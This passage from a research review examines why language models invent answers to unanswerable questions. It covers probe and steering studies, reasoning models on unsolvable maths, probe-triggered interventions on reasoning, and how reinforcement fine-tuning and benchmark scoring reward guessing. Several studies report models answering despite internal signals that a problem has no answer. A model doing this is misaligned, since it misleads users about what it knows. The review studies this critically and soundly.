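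Du and Hu therefore also built a direction from the models' behaviour. Using only impossible prompts, they took the average state before replies that noted the problem and subtracted the average state before replies that ignored it. In the six combinations of model and domain with the best-checked labels, this direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the refusal direction.

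The cosine of 0.40 probably understates the true alignment. Each behaviour direction is estimated from only about 50 prompts in a space with thousands of dimensions, and random error in such an estimate tends to lower its cosine with any other direction. The uncertainty is also large, as the 95% intervals for three of the eight combinations tested include zero. Recognition and behaviour are clearly related here, but we can't determine from this measurement how much of the signal is lost between them.

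*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that the refusal direction is the right comparison. Lim and colleagues extracted one abstention direction from three kinds of unanswerable question: passages without the answer, unsolvable maths and false premises. It overlapped only partly with the refusal direction, and the two produced different kinds of reply. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but when they added the abstention direction, the model replied that there was no record of any such person. When they added the refusal direction instead, it replied "I can't provide information on that."

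### Steering towards and away from "no answer"

Du and Hu steered four models to test whether the impossibility direction affects their replies. They added the direction on answerable prompts to see whether the models would start objecting to sound questions, and subtracted it on impossible prompts to see whether they would stop noting the problem. They counted only prompts on which the model had not already behaved that way without steering. For example, Mistral-7B noted the problem in 29 of 50 impossible maths prompts, so only those 29 counted in the subtraction test.

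The table gives the largest effect across four strengths, in percentage points above the effect of a random direction of the same size.

| Model | Maths, added | Maths, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Only Mistral-7B changed by more than 30 points in both directions and in both domains. The other three models often produced garbled text before their behaviour changed much. At the second-highest steering strength, about 10% of Mistral's replies were garbled, compared with 32% to 46% for the others.

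Some of these effects rest on few prompts. Subtracting the direction from Gemma on code could affect only 15 prompts, so the 40-point effect amounts to six replies. At the next strength up, the effect was zero, although little of the text was garbled. Mistral's results on code are more convincing because the effect grew as the direction was added more strongly, from 2 points at the two weakest strengths to 13 and then 35.

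The labels are another source of doubt. AI tools did most of the labelling, and the first author reviewed only uncertain cases. Du and Hu first detected objections by keywords, so a reply that stated an answer and then added an irrelevant warning about errors could count as an objection. Stricter scoring lowered 17 of the 24 effects, including those on passages, and led to the more cautious conclusions in the current paper. The remaining effects are therefore more trustworthy than the original ones.

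Steering worked poorly on questions about passages. Adding the direction raised abstention on answerable questions by only 4 to 24 points, and subtracting it was almost impossible to test because the models rarely abstained without steering. Lavi and colleagues found much larger effects on passage questions, but they chose their direction for its effect on abstention and used a prompt that invited models to abstain.

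The main experiment also never adds the direction when a model is about to answer an impossible question, which would be the most useful test. A broader run on 16 models comes closer to that test. At the best strength for each model, steering reduced invented answers to impossible questions by 13 points in maths and 9 in code, but by less than half a point for passages. These figures come from automatic phrase matching and don't subtract the effect of a random direction. In an earlier version of this run, strong steering made one Qwen model reject every maths prompt, whether impossible or sound.

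If models mostly failed because a clear signal was slightly too weak to change the reply, we might expect steering to help more. It may mainly change replies that were already borderline. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this on wrong answers. Steering along a difference of means raised the share of uncertain errors that became abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points, but the share of confident errors that did so by only 2 to 5 points. Random directions had a much smaller effect. So steering can have a real effect and still leave most confident invented answers in place.

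### The signal before instruction tuning

Du and Hu also compared six models with their base versions, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. The impossibility direction worked just as well in the base versions, with an average AUROC of 0.977 on maths. This suggests that models learn during pretraining to distinguish impossible expressions from sound ones, which is plausible because many textbooks and error messages explain the difference.

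The cosine with the refusal direction was also low in the base versions. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.037 on average, with changes from −0.008 to 0.110, so it didn't separate the two directions. Du and Hu conclude that most of the separation exists before instruction tuning.

The recognition signal's distance from harm refusal is less surprising than it sounds, because the refusal direction starts as a difference between harmful and harmless text, and there is little reason to expect text about harm to resemble an undefined cotangent. In the base version of the largest model, which rarely refuses anything, the direction may represent little more than this difference in content. Du and Hu couldn't build the behaviour direction for base models, because those models don't follow instructions well enough to supply the labels. The comparison therefore shows when the recognition signal and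 its distance from harm refusal appear, but not when models acquire the habit of answering impossible questions or how reinforcement learning affects that habit.

### How strong is the case for a routing failure?

The best support for a routing failure doesn't involve the refusal direction at all. We can estimate how well the signal works on the impossible questions that a model still answers. Suppose the model notes the problem in a share f of impossible prompts, and the overall AUROC is A. Even if the signal were perfect on the prompts where the model notes the problem, its AUROC on the rest would have to be at least

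(A − f)/(1 − f).

For Qwen3-14B on maths, A is 0.988 and f is 28/48, so the signal must score at least about 0.97 on the impossible prompts that the model answers. For Mistral-7B, A is 0.909 and f is 0.58, so it must score at least 0.78. These minimums are approximate because f comes from a small sample and A from a larger test set, but they show that the high average can't come only from the questions the models handled well.

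A routing failure is therefore the better explanation for many of the simple maths questions, provided that the direction detects more than symbols. The case is weaker for trigonometry and missing methods, and weaker still for passages. The word "routing" may also overstate the findings, because the experiments don't identify a missing connection between recognition and the reply.

### Problems that become impossible in the working

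Many impossible maths problems look normal until someone tries to solve them. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) altered problems from existing tests to make 1,129 of this kind. In one, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two-thirds on rent, donates three-quarters of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which leaves him with −$200. In the original, he donates only a quarter of the rest and has $800 left.

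Ma and colleagues tested 19 models, without telling them that a problem might be faulty. A reply scored 1 if it correctly explained the fault and proposed a valid fix, 0.5 if it partly did so and 0 if it missed the fault. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Originals solved | Score on faulty versions | Score on faulty versions of problems it could solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
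| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Grok 3, reasoning | 94% | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The last two columns are almost the same, so weak maths doesn't explain most of the failures. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more of the original problems than GPT-4o but scored less than half as much on the faulty ones. The reasoning models in the table did much better, though such models often repeated themselves and kept revising their working without reaching a conclusion. The scores are somewhat uncertain because DeepSeek-V3, which marked the answers, scored only 0.59 on the same test.

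Ma and colleagues then showed some of the models short phrases taken out of context, such as "there are 2.5 people", and asked whether they made sense. General and reasoning models usually recognised that they didn't, while several models specialised in maths did noticeably worse. *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gave exact scores for two sets of 30 statements. GPT-4 identified all the statements in one set as unreasonable and about 97% of those in the other, but the test included no reasonable statements for comparison.

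A model can also recognise that "2.5 people" is absurd more easily when it reads the phrase than when it has to calculate the number and then check it. A model could fail on Zaid's budget because it never connects the result to the rule that he can't spend money he doesn't have.

A simple instruction to be critical raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the faulty problems from 0.44 to 0.67, while its accuracy on the originals fell only from 88% to 87%. As with other hints, the instruction may have worked by triggering a new check.

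Du and Hu suggest that the failures in this study come from routing, but they didn't examine hidden states on its problems. Their signal comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any working. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, points to a limit of this approach. Steering with features found at the decision token carried over well to flawed maths problems but poorly to passage questions that need several steps. The study's explanation is that the fault in those questions emerges only when the model combines the facts.

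### Knowing that a problem is unsolvable and saying so

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tested the routing account on maths word problems and competition problems. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by missing or contradictory information. One probe predicted whether the problem was unsolvable, and another predicted whether the model would treat it as unsolvable in its reply. Unlike Du and Hu, they read the hidden states while the model was writing.

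They also tested prompts hinting that the problem might be unsolvable. For unsolvable problems, the last two columns show how often a strong hint changed one probe's prediction but not the other's.

| Model | AUROC, really unsolvable | AUROC, treated as unsolvable | Only the "treated as" probe changed | Only the "really" probe changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.84 | 36% | 13% |
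| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 30% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 27% | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 55% | 8% |

Xiros and colleagues conclude that hints mostly change a model's replies about whether a problem is solvable, rather than its internal knowledge. This agrees with the passage study by Slobodkin and colleagues, in which a hint greatly changed the replies but barely changed the probe scores.

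However, part of the contrast comes from how the probes were trained, which was on hidden states from all the prompts combined, with and without hints. The first probe predicts whether a problem is really unsolvable. That doesn't depend on the prompt, so training rewards the probe for ignoring hints. The second probe has to respond to hints because it predicts what the model says, which varies with the prompt. Its task is also easier, because it reads states from the text in which the model gives its verdict.

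The first probe's scores were modest. Its AUROC on Llama was only 0.66, so many of Llama's invented answers to these problems could be encoding failures, even though Du and Hu found a strong signal in the same model for short impossible expressions.

### A wide gap in a clinical study

A study outside maths reports an even larger gap between hidden states and replies. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model was asked whether each case needed action. A probe on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but its replies caught only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. These questions all have answers, so the study is evidence about whether models use the information a probe can read, not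 about how they handle unanswerable questions.

Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But the 45.1% covers only the hazardous cases, and the replies correctly cleared 84.4% of the harmless ones. The balanced accuracy, about 65%, is fairer to compare with the 98.2%. The scoring method also missed many warnings because it looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and overlooked "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better method, the measured share of hazards caught rose to 72.9%.

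The probe's score may also be inflated. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier with no medical knowledge could get an AUROC of about 0.83 by labelling every physician-written case a hazard. The probe already reached 0.96 at the model's first layer, where the states reflect little more than the words in the text, so it may have learned a good deal about who wrote each case.

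Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards by changing the models' internal states:

- They changed medical concepts in a second model, Steerling-8B, which is built to process text through labelled concepts. The best setting in the main test corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 that the model had caught, and changing random concepts did about as well.
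- They set 20 hazard-related features in Qwen to the levels typical of hazards it had caught. This changed none of its decisions.
- They pushed Qwen's states at one layer from those typical of missed hazards towards those typical of caught ones. At the highest strength, this corrected 16 of 79 and lost 5 of 65.
- They did the same at the layer where the probe worked best, which corrected 19 of 79 and lost 4 of 65.

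The last two methods helped somewhat, but the better of them still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues take this as evidence that models encode knowledge that current methods can't turn into action. But the result would be much the same if the probe relied largely on writing style, because the interventions would then have less medical knowledge to bring out.

They also suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends risky cases to a person, so the model wouldn't have to act on the signal. Testing this properly would take many more cases from a single source. The real patient messages included only 12 hazards, and Qwen's replies caught three of them under the original scoring.

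## Reasoning models on unsolvable maths, and the training behind their answers

A reasoning model can write thousands of words of working before it replies, so it has many chances to discover that a problem has no solution. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how five open models handle such problems. DeepSeek made three of them by training Llama and Qwen models on the working of its own reasoning model, R1. The other two belong to the Qwen3 family.

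The problems came from SUM, or Synthetic Unanswerable Math, which Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built from competition problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make each problem unsolvable in one of five ways:

- delete a necessary condition
- make a condition vague
- add a condition that conflicts with reality
- ask about something the problem doesn't mention
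- remove the question itself

In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. Without the words "starting with 1", it could also be 37, if the numbers ran from 27 to 44. One model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Song and colleagues checked a sample of the altered problems by hand and judged that 87% were unsolvable. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 SUM problems for their analysis, so over a hundred of these may have had an answer. Liu and colleagues measured abstention rates on a separate set of 284 problems that people had checked.

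### Inventing an answer or never reaching one

Liu and colleagues told the models to use only the information in the problem, make no extra assumptions, and reply "I don't know" with a reason if the problem was unsolvable. Sometimes the models still invented an answer instead of abstaining, as when one added a $9.99 handling charge that wasn't in the problem. At other times they kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit. One problem used the symbol ⊗ for an undefined operation, and a model kept returning to the missing definition, trying out meanings and starting again.

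| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Never concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

In most of the failures, therefore, the model never gave an answer, so these were not hallucinations. Some of these models might have abstained if allowed more tokens. On UMWP, a set of easier school problems altered by hand, the Llama model instead invented answers to 53% of the unsolvable problems and failed to conclude on only 16%.

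### Interrupting the reasoning

To find out whether the models had recognised the fault before they failed, Liu and colleagues stopped them partway and asked for an immediate answer. They interrupted unfinished attempts wherever the model wrote "wait", and used paragraph breaks for attempts that ended in an invented answer. When interrupted, the models could abstain in more than half of the unfinished attempts. They could also do so in a notable share of the attempts that ended in an invented answer, and larger models did so more often.

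Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often know that a problem is unsolvable and answer it anyway. But each attempt had many stopping points, and the count seems to include any problem on which the model abstained at least once. Some of these abstentions could be due to chance, as with Kim and colleagues' repeated rewordings. The models also abstained at fewer of the stops, and with less confidence, in failed attempts than in successful ones.

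At each stop, Liu and colleagues also asked the model to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models explained correctly for a high share of the problems. This rules out some lucky abstentions, but asking the question reveals that the problem has a fault, and the figures don't show how often the models would wrongly find fault with an answerable problem.

Doubts in a model's working are also weak evidence on their own. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models express more uncertainty in their working than in their final replies. But when they counted those doubts as abstentions, the models also appeared to abstain on more answerable questions. The problem was worst for models such as s1.1, whose developers encouraged it to write "Wait" and check its work.

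Liu and colleagues then looked for signs of recognition in the models' internal states. They trained linear probes on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, using the attention output at tokens throughout the reasoning. At each point in the reasoning, they classified the problem by averaging the probe's predictions over all the tokens so far. Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. Over the full reasoning, the AUROC on SUM was between 0.88 and 0.94.

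The rise could mean that recognition develops as the model works through the problem, or that the probe detects what the model has already written. If the model has written that the problem never defines ⊗, a classifier given only that text would also do well, and Liu and colleagues did not test one. Du and Hu avoided this difficulty by reading the hidden states before the model wrote any working.

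The published scores are averages, so they also don't show that the probe works well just before a model invents an answer. Even if the probe were perfect on the problems where the model abstained, its AUROC on the rest would have to be at least 0.85 in all five models. But most of the rest are unfinished attempts, in which the model may have spent thousands of tokens discussing the missing information. If the probe were also perfect on those, its AUROC on the invented answers alone could be as low as 0.55 to 0.65.

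### Monitoring the model and stepping in

Liu and colleagues used the probe to build a remedy that needs no retraining. At the end of each passage of reasoning, the probe estimates the chance that the problem is unsolvable. If this exceeds a threshold, the system inserts a note into the model's working. The note contains a warning that information may be missing, and instructions to make no unstated assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on any. The system also pushes the model to finish early.

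| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems, before | After | Solved solvable problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The gains were large, and accuracy fell only slightly. The extra abstentions seem well founded, since the Llama model gave the right reason for about 87% of its abstentions with the remedy, compared with 85% without it.

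The instruction probably accounts for much of the improvement. When the probe fired, Liu and colleagues asked for an immediate answer, once before inserting the instruction and once after. The Llama model said "I don't know" on 30% of the problems before and 78% after. So without the instruction, the model usually didn't abstain even when the probe had detected a fault. The study has no control in which the instruction appears at random points, so it is unclear how much the timing contributes.

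They did compare the probe with a simpler trigger, which inserted the instruction whenever the model gave "I don't know" as an interim answer. On SUM, all five models abstained more often with the probe. On UMWP, Qwen3-8B abstained more often with the simpler trigger (91% compared with 87%) but solved fewer of the solvable problems (90% compared with 94%).

When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished early without the instruction, it reached a conclusion and abstained more often, but it also invented answers to 35% of the unsolvable problems, up from 25%. Endless reasoning therefore does not always mean that the model has recognised the fault and needs only permission to stop.

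### When the missing fact is hard to find

Models may fail to recognise that some problems are unanswerable. *TREECUT* (Ouyang, 2025) generates problems about food prices in which one price depends on another. For example, a burger costs $14, three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, and a BLT sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs. An egg therefore costs $8 and the sandwich $11. Without the sentence linking eggs to burgers, there is only one equation for the two unknown prices, so the problem has no single answer.

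Because a program writes the problems, Ouyang could choose how many steps lead to the answer and which link to remove. The prompt told the models to say if a problem lacked the information to solve it. These are the results for 100 problems of each kind at each length:

| Steps to the answer | GPT-4o, answerable solved | GPT-4o, unanswerable recognised | o3-mini, answerable solved | o3-mini, unanswerable recognised |
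|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 86% | 100% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 81% | 100% | 77% |
| 6 | 85% | 55% | 100% | 82% |
| 8 | 84% | 39% | 100% | 77% |

On eight-step problems, GPT-4o could still do most of the arithmetic but missed most of the gaps. The prompt invited it to report gaps, so a lack of permission can't explain the misses. It wrongly called only 2% of the answerable problems unanswerable, so it wasn't guessing.

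The position of the gap mattered too. With eight steps, GPT-4o invented answers more than 60% of the time when the missing link was near the middle of the chain, but less than half the time when it was near either end. A failure to find the gap would explain this better than a general reluctance to abstain, which should depend little on where the gap is. A missing link next to the price in question, or next to the one known price, is easier to overlook when reading the problem but is reached sooner when solving it. Ouyang did not examine hidden states, so GPT-4o may still have detected some of the gaps it filled.

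The reasoning model o3-mini solved every answerable problem but did worst on the shortest unanswerable ones, where the missing information should be easiest to spot. Ouyang reports that it tended to make up assumptions in these cases. This looks more like a failure to choose to abstain than a failure to recognise that the problems were unanswerable.

### What reinforcement fine-tuning does to abstention

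Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model attempts many problems and receives a reward for each correct answer. Song and colleagues trained four small models this way on about 40,000 competition problems. Each prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

All four models abstained less often on unanswerable questions after the training. On UMWP, for instance, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B abstained 30% of the time before the training and 8% after. We would expect this drop because every training problem had an answer, which meant that the models were never rewarded for saying "I don't know".

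Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones from SUM and rewarded "I don't know" on those. In this table, each cell gives the result after standard training, then after training with the mixture:

| Model | Abstained, UMWP | Abstained, SelfAware | Solved, school problems | Solved, 2023 competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 90% / 88% | 55% / 47% |
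| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 90% / 85% | 57% / 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 80% / 80% | 57% / 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 83% / 79% | 15% / 12% |

Three of the models changed a lot. The small maths model learned to abstain reliably only when at least 30% of its training problems were unsolvable.

Song and colleagues take the results on SelfAware, which contains no maths training material, as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they tested only SelfAware's unanswerable questions. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to any question outside maths would score 100%. All the answerable questions they tested were mathematical, so it is unknown how often the models would wrongly say "I don't know" to factual questions that have answers.

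The scoring may also exaggerate the effects of standard training. A reply counted as an abstention only if it gave "I don't know" in the required format, so a model that pointed out the missing condition and then answered under an explicit assumption would count as failing.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern across a much wider range of questions. They compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models correctly abstained 24% less often on average, and they did worse even in maths and science. Giving s1.1 up to eight times as many tokens for reasoning made its answers more accurate, but its abstention rate stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

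These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since both reasoning models had learned mainly by imitating written reasoning. Tülu 3, an open family of models, provides better evidence because its developers released a version after each stage of training. On most kinds of question, abstention improved as the model learned from example replies and then from pairs of better and worse replies, but fell during reinforcement learning with checkable answers. On questions with missing context, however, abstention fell most sharply when the model learned from example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest this may be because the examples included few such questions.

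Results from 2026 show that the effect is not universal. Reasoning made GPT-6 Sol do worse on MetaMedQA's questions about fictional organs, but three recent models distinguished Yang and Wang's harder flawed problems from the sound ones without error. These studies don't compare training stages, but they show that a strong reasoning model can also be good at abstaining.

### Why a guess pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a general explanation for why training doesn't remove invented answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining, so developers who optimise models for such tests will favour models that guess.

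The proposed solution is to penalise mistakes and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2. The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but this is an error, because a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 67%.

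In a 2026 version of the argument, Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for evaluations that state their penalties. They want developers to rescore existing benchmarks this way, because tests made specifically to measure hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

The argument explains why a developer might end up with a model that guesses, but evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, as OpenAI acknowledges in its own post about *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Somebody has to train the model on a similar reward or use the scores to choose between versions. Song and colleagues did the first in their standard training, and abstention fell as the argument predicts.

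The same post reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. Developers can evidently reduce hallucinations even while most benchmarks still reward guessing.

The argument also fits hard questions better than unanswerable ones. Its formal version assumes that some reply other than an abstention would earn the point. If no answer exists, a guess earns nothing, though right-or-wrong grading doesn't penalise it either. The incentive to guess comes from the rest of the test, because if every question there has an answer, a model gains nothing by checking whether one exists.

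Including unanswerable questions can change this without any penalty for mistakes. Suppose a model gives a probability q that a problem is faulty, and would solve it with probability p if it were sound. Under the reward that Song and colleagues used for their mixture, abstaining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)p. Abstaining pays when

q > (1 − q)p.

q has to exceed 44% for a problem that the model would solve 80% of the time, but only 9% for one that it would solve 10% of the time. The reward therefore encourages a model to abstain on hard problems that are very probably sound. This could explain some of the lost accuracy in the competition, although Song and colleagues don't report how many of the new errors were abstentions.

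A penalty for mistakes also works only if the model is less confident when a question has no answer. Wagner's models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. A model that is 90% sure of an invented answer would still give it when t = 0.75. The paper itself acknowledges that ambiguous questions don't fit its definition of an error, because what counts as a mistake depends on what the user meant.

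### Can one training example teach a model to abstain?

A model that already recognises many unanswerable questions might need very little training to change its behaviour. In November 2026, Li and Gu reported that training on a single problem was enough. It was the payphone problem, which leaves out the call's opening rate.

Their method, AbstentionOPSD, uses two copies of the same Qwen3 model. One copy stays fixed and gets an instruction to answer if the information allows it and to abstain otherwise. The other gets no such instruction and writes 32 replies to the payphone problem. Training then adjusts the second copy so that its probabilities for each next token come closer to those of the instructed copy. Li and Gu ran this process ten times, so the training used 320 replies to a single problem. As in Ahn and colleagues' self-distillation on faulty questions, no stronger model supplied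 the answers.

They tested the models on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions in maths, history and science:

| Model and method | Answerable, correct | Answerable, wrongly abstained | Unanswerable, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 90.6% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, with the instruction | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 0.9% | 76.7% |
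| Qwen3-4B, trained on one problem | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 92.1% | 0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the instruction | 90.0% | 0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on one problem | 89.1% | 2.6% | 85.9% |

Li and Gu argue that the training brought out an ability the model already had. In the original Qwen3-4B, a probe at the end of the reasoning separated answerable from unanswerable problems with an average AUROC of 0.957 across layers. Without refitting, the same probe scored 0.955 on the trained model. The training had barely changed the signal, though it was already strong. Du and Hu's finding that recognition of impossible expressions appears before instruction tuning also makes an existing ability plausible.

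The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Before training, Qwen3-4B identified the problem in its working for 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but answered 135 of those anyway. After training, it identified the problem for 356 and answered only 16 of them. The lower rate of answering would account for about three-quarters of the improvement even if the model had still identified the problem for only 316 questions. The rest came from identifying the problem more often, so the training improved the model's recognition as well as making it more likely to act on that recognition in its reply.

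A control experiment shows that the missing information mattered. When Li and Gu trained the model on the problem with the opening rate of 25 cents a minute restored, it abstained on 45.8% of the unanswerable questions, slightly less than before training. If ten updates on a payphone problem had a general effect, it should have appeared here too.

Two of their weaker training examples support the same conclusion in a way that Li and Gu don't mention. Both came from the pool of supposedly unanswerable problems, and neither improved abstention much. But both problems have answers, so they give the instructed copy no reason to abstain. One is to find the largest angle of a triangle in which two angles are two and three times the smallest. The angles must be 30°, 60° and 90°, so the answer is 90°. The other is to find the smallest number of coins someone could have had before finding 53 more,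 if the new total exceeds 200 and divides equally among eight bags. The answer is 155.

The training also appears to have made Qwen3-4B more likely to abstain in general. The trained model gave 12 fewer correct answers to the answerable questions than the original, and it wrongly abstained on 11 of them. It also abstained more than the instructed copy it was learning from, on both unanswerable and answerable questions. If the training had only brought out the behaviour that the instruction produces, we would expect results closer to the instructed copy's.

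Another of Li and Gu's training examples, a request for "a clear and concise answer to a general question" with no question attached, did come that close. After training on it, Qwen3-4B abstained on 76.2% of the unanswerable questions. On the answerable ones, it wrongly abstained on 0.6% and its accuracy was 91.5%. This is better evidence of release than the payphone result, because abstention rose by 29 points with no loss of accuracy.

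The two explanations are compatible. Training can make a model more willing to abstain in general and still affect mostly unanswerable questions, if a good signal already separates them from the rest. In the payphone experiment, abstention rose by 39 points on unanswerable questions and 3 points on answerable ones. Training seems to have lowered the threshold at which an existing signal triggers abstention, slightly too far for some difficult questions. Li and Gu note that longer training raises false alarms on graduate-level science, where a gap in the model's knowledge can look like missing information in the question.

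It is less certain how far the effect extends, because many of the test questions lack information in an obvious way. One is "What is its oscillation frequency?", with no indication of what "it" is. More than half of the unanswerable questions came from AbstentionBench, whose maths and science versions remove all the context before the final question. The test included no set of questions with false premises, and none of TreeCut's long chains with one missing link. A lower threshold would help little on those questions if the model has no signal that anything is wrong.
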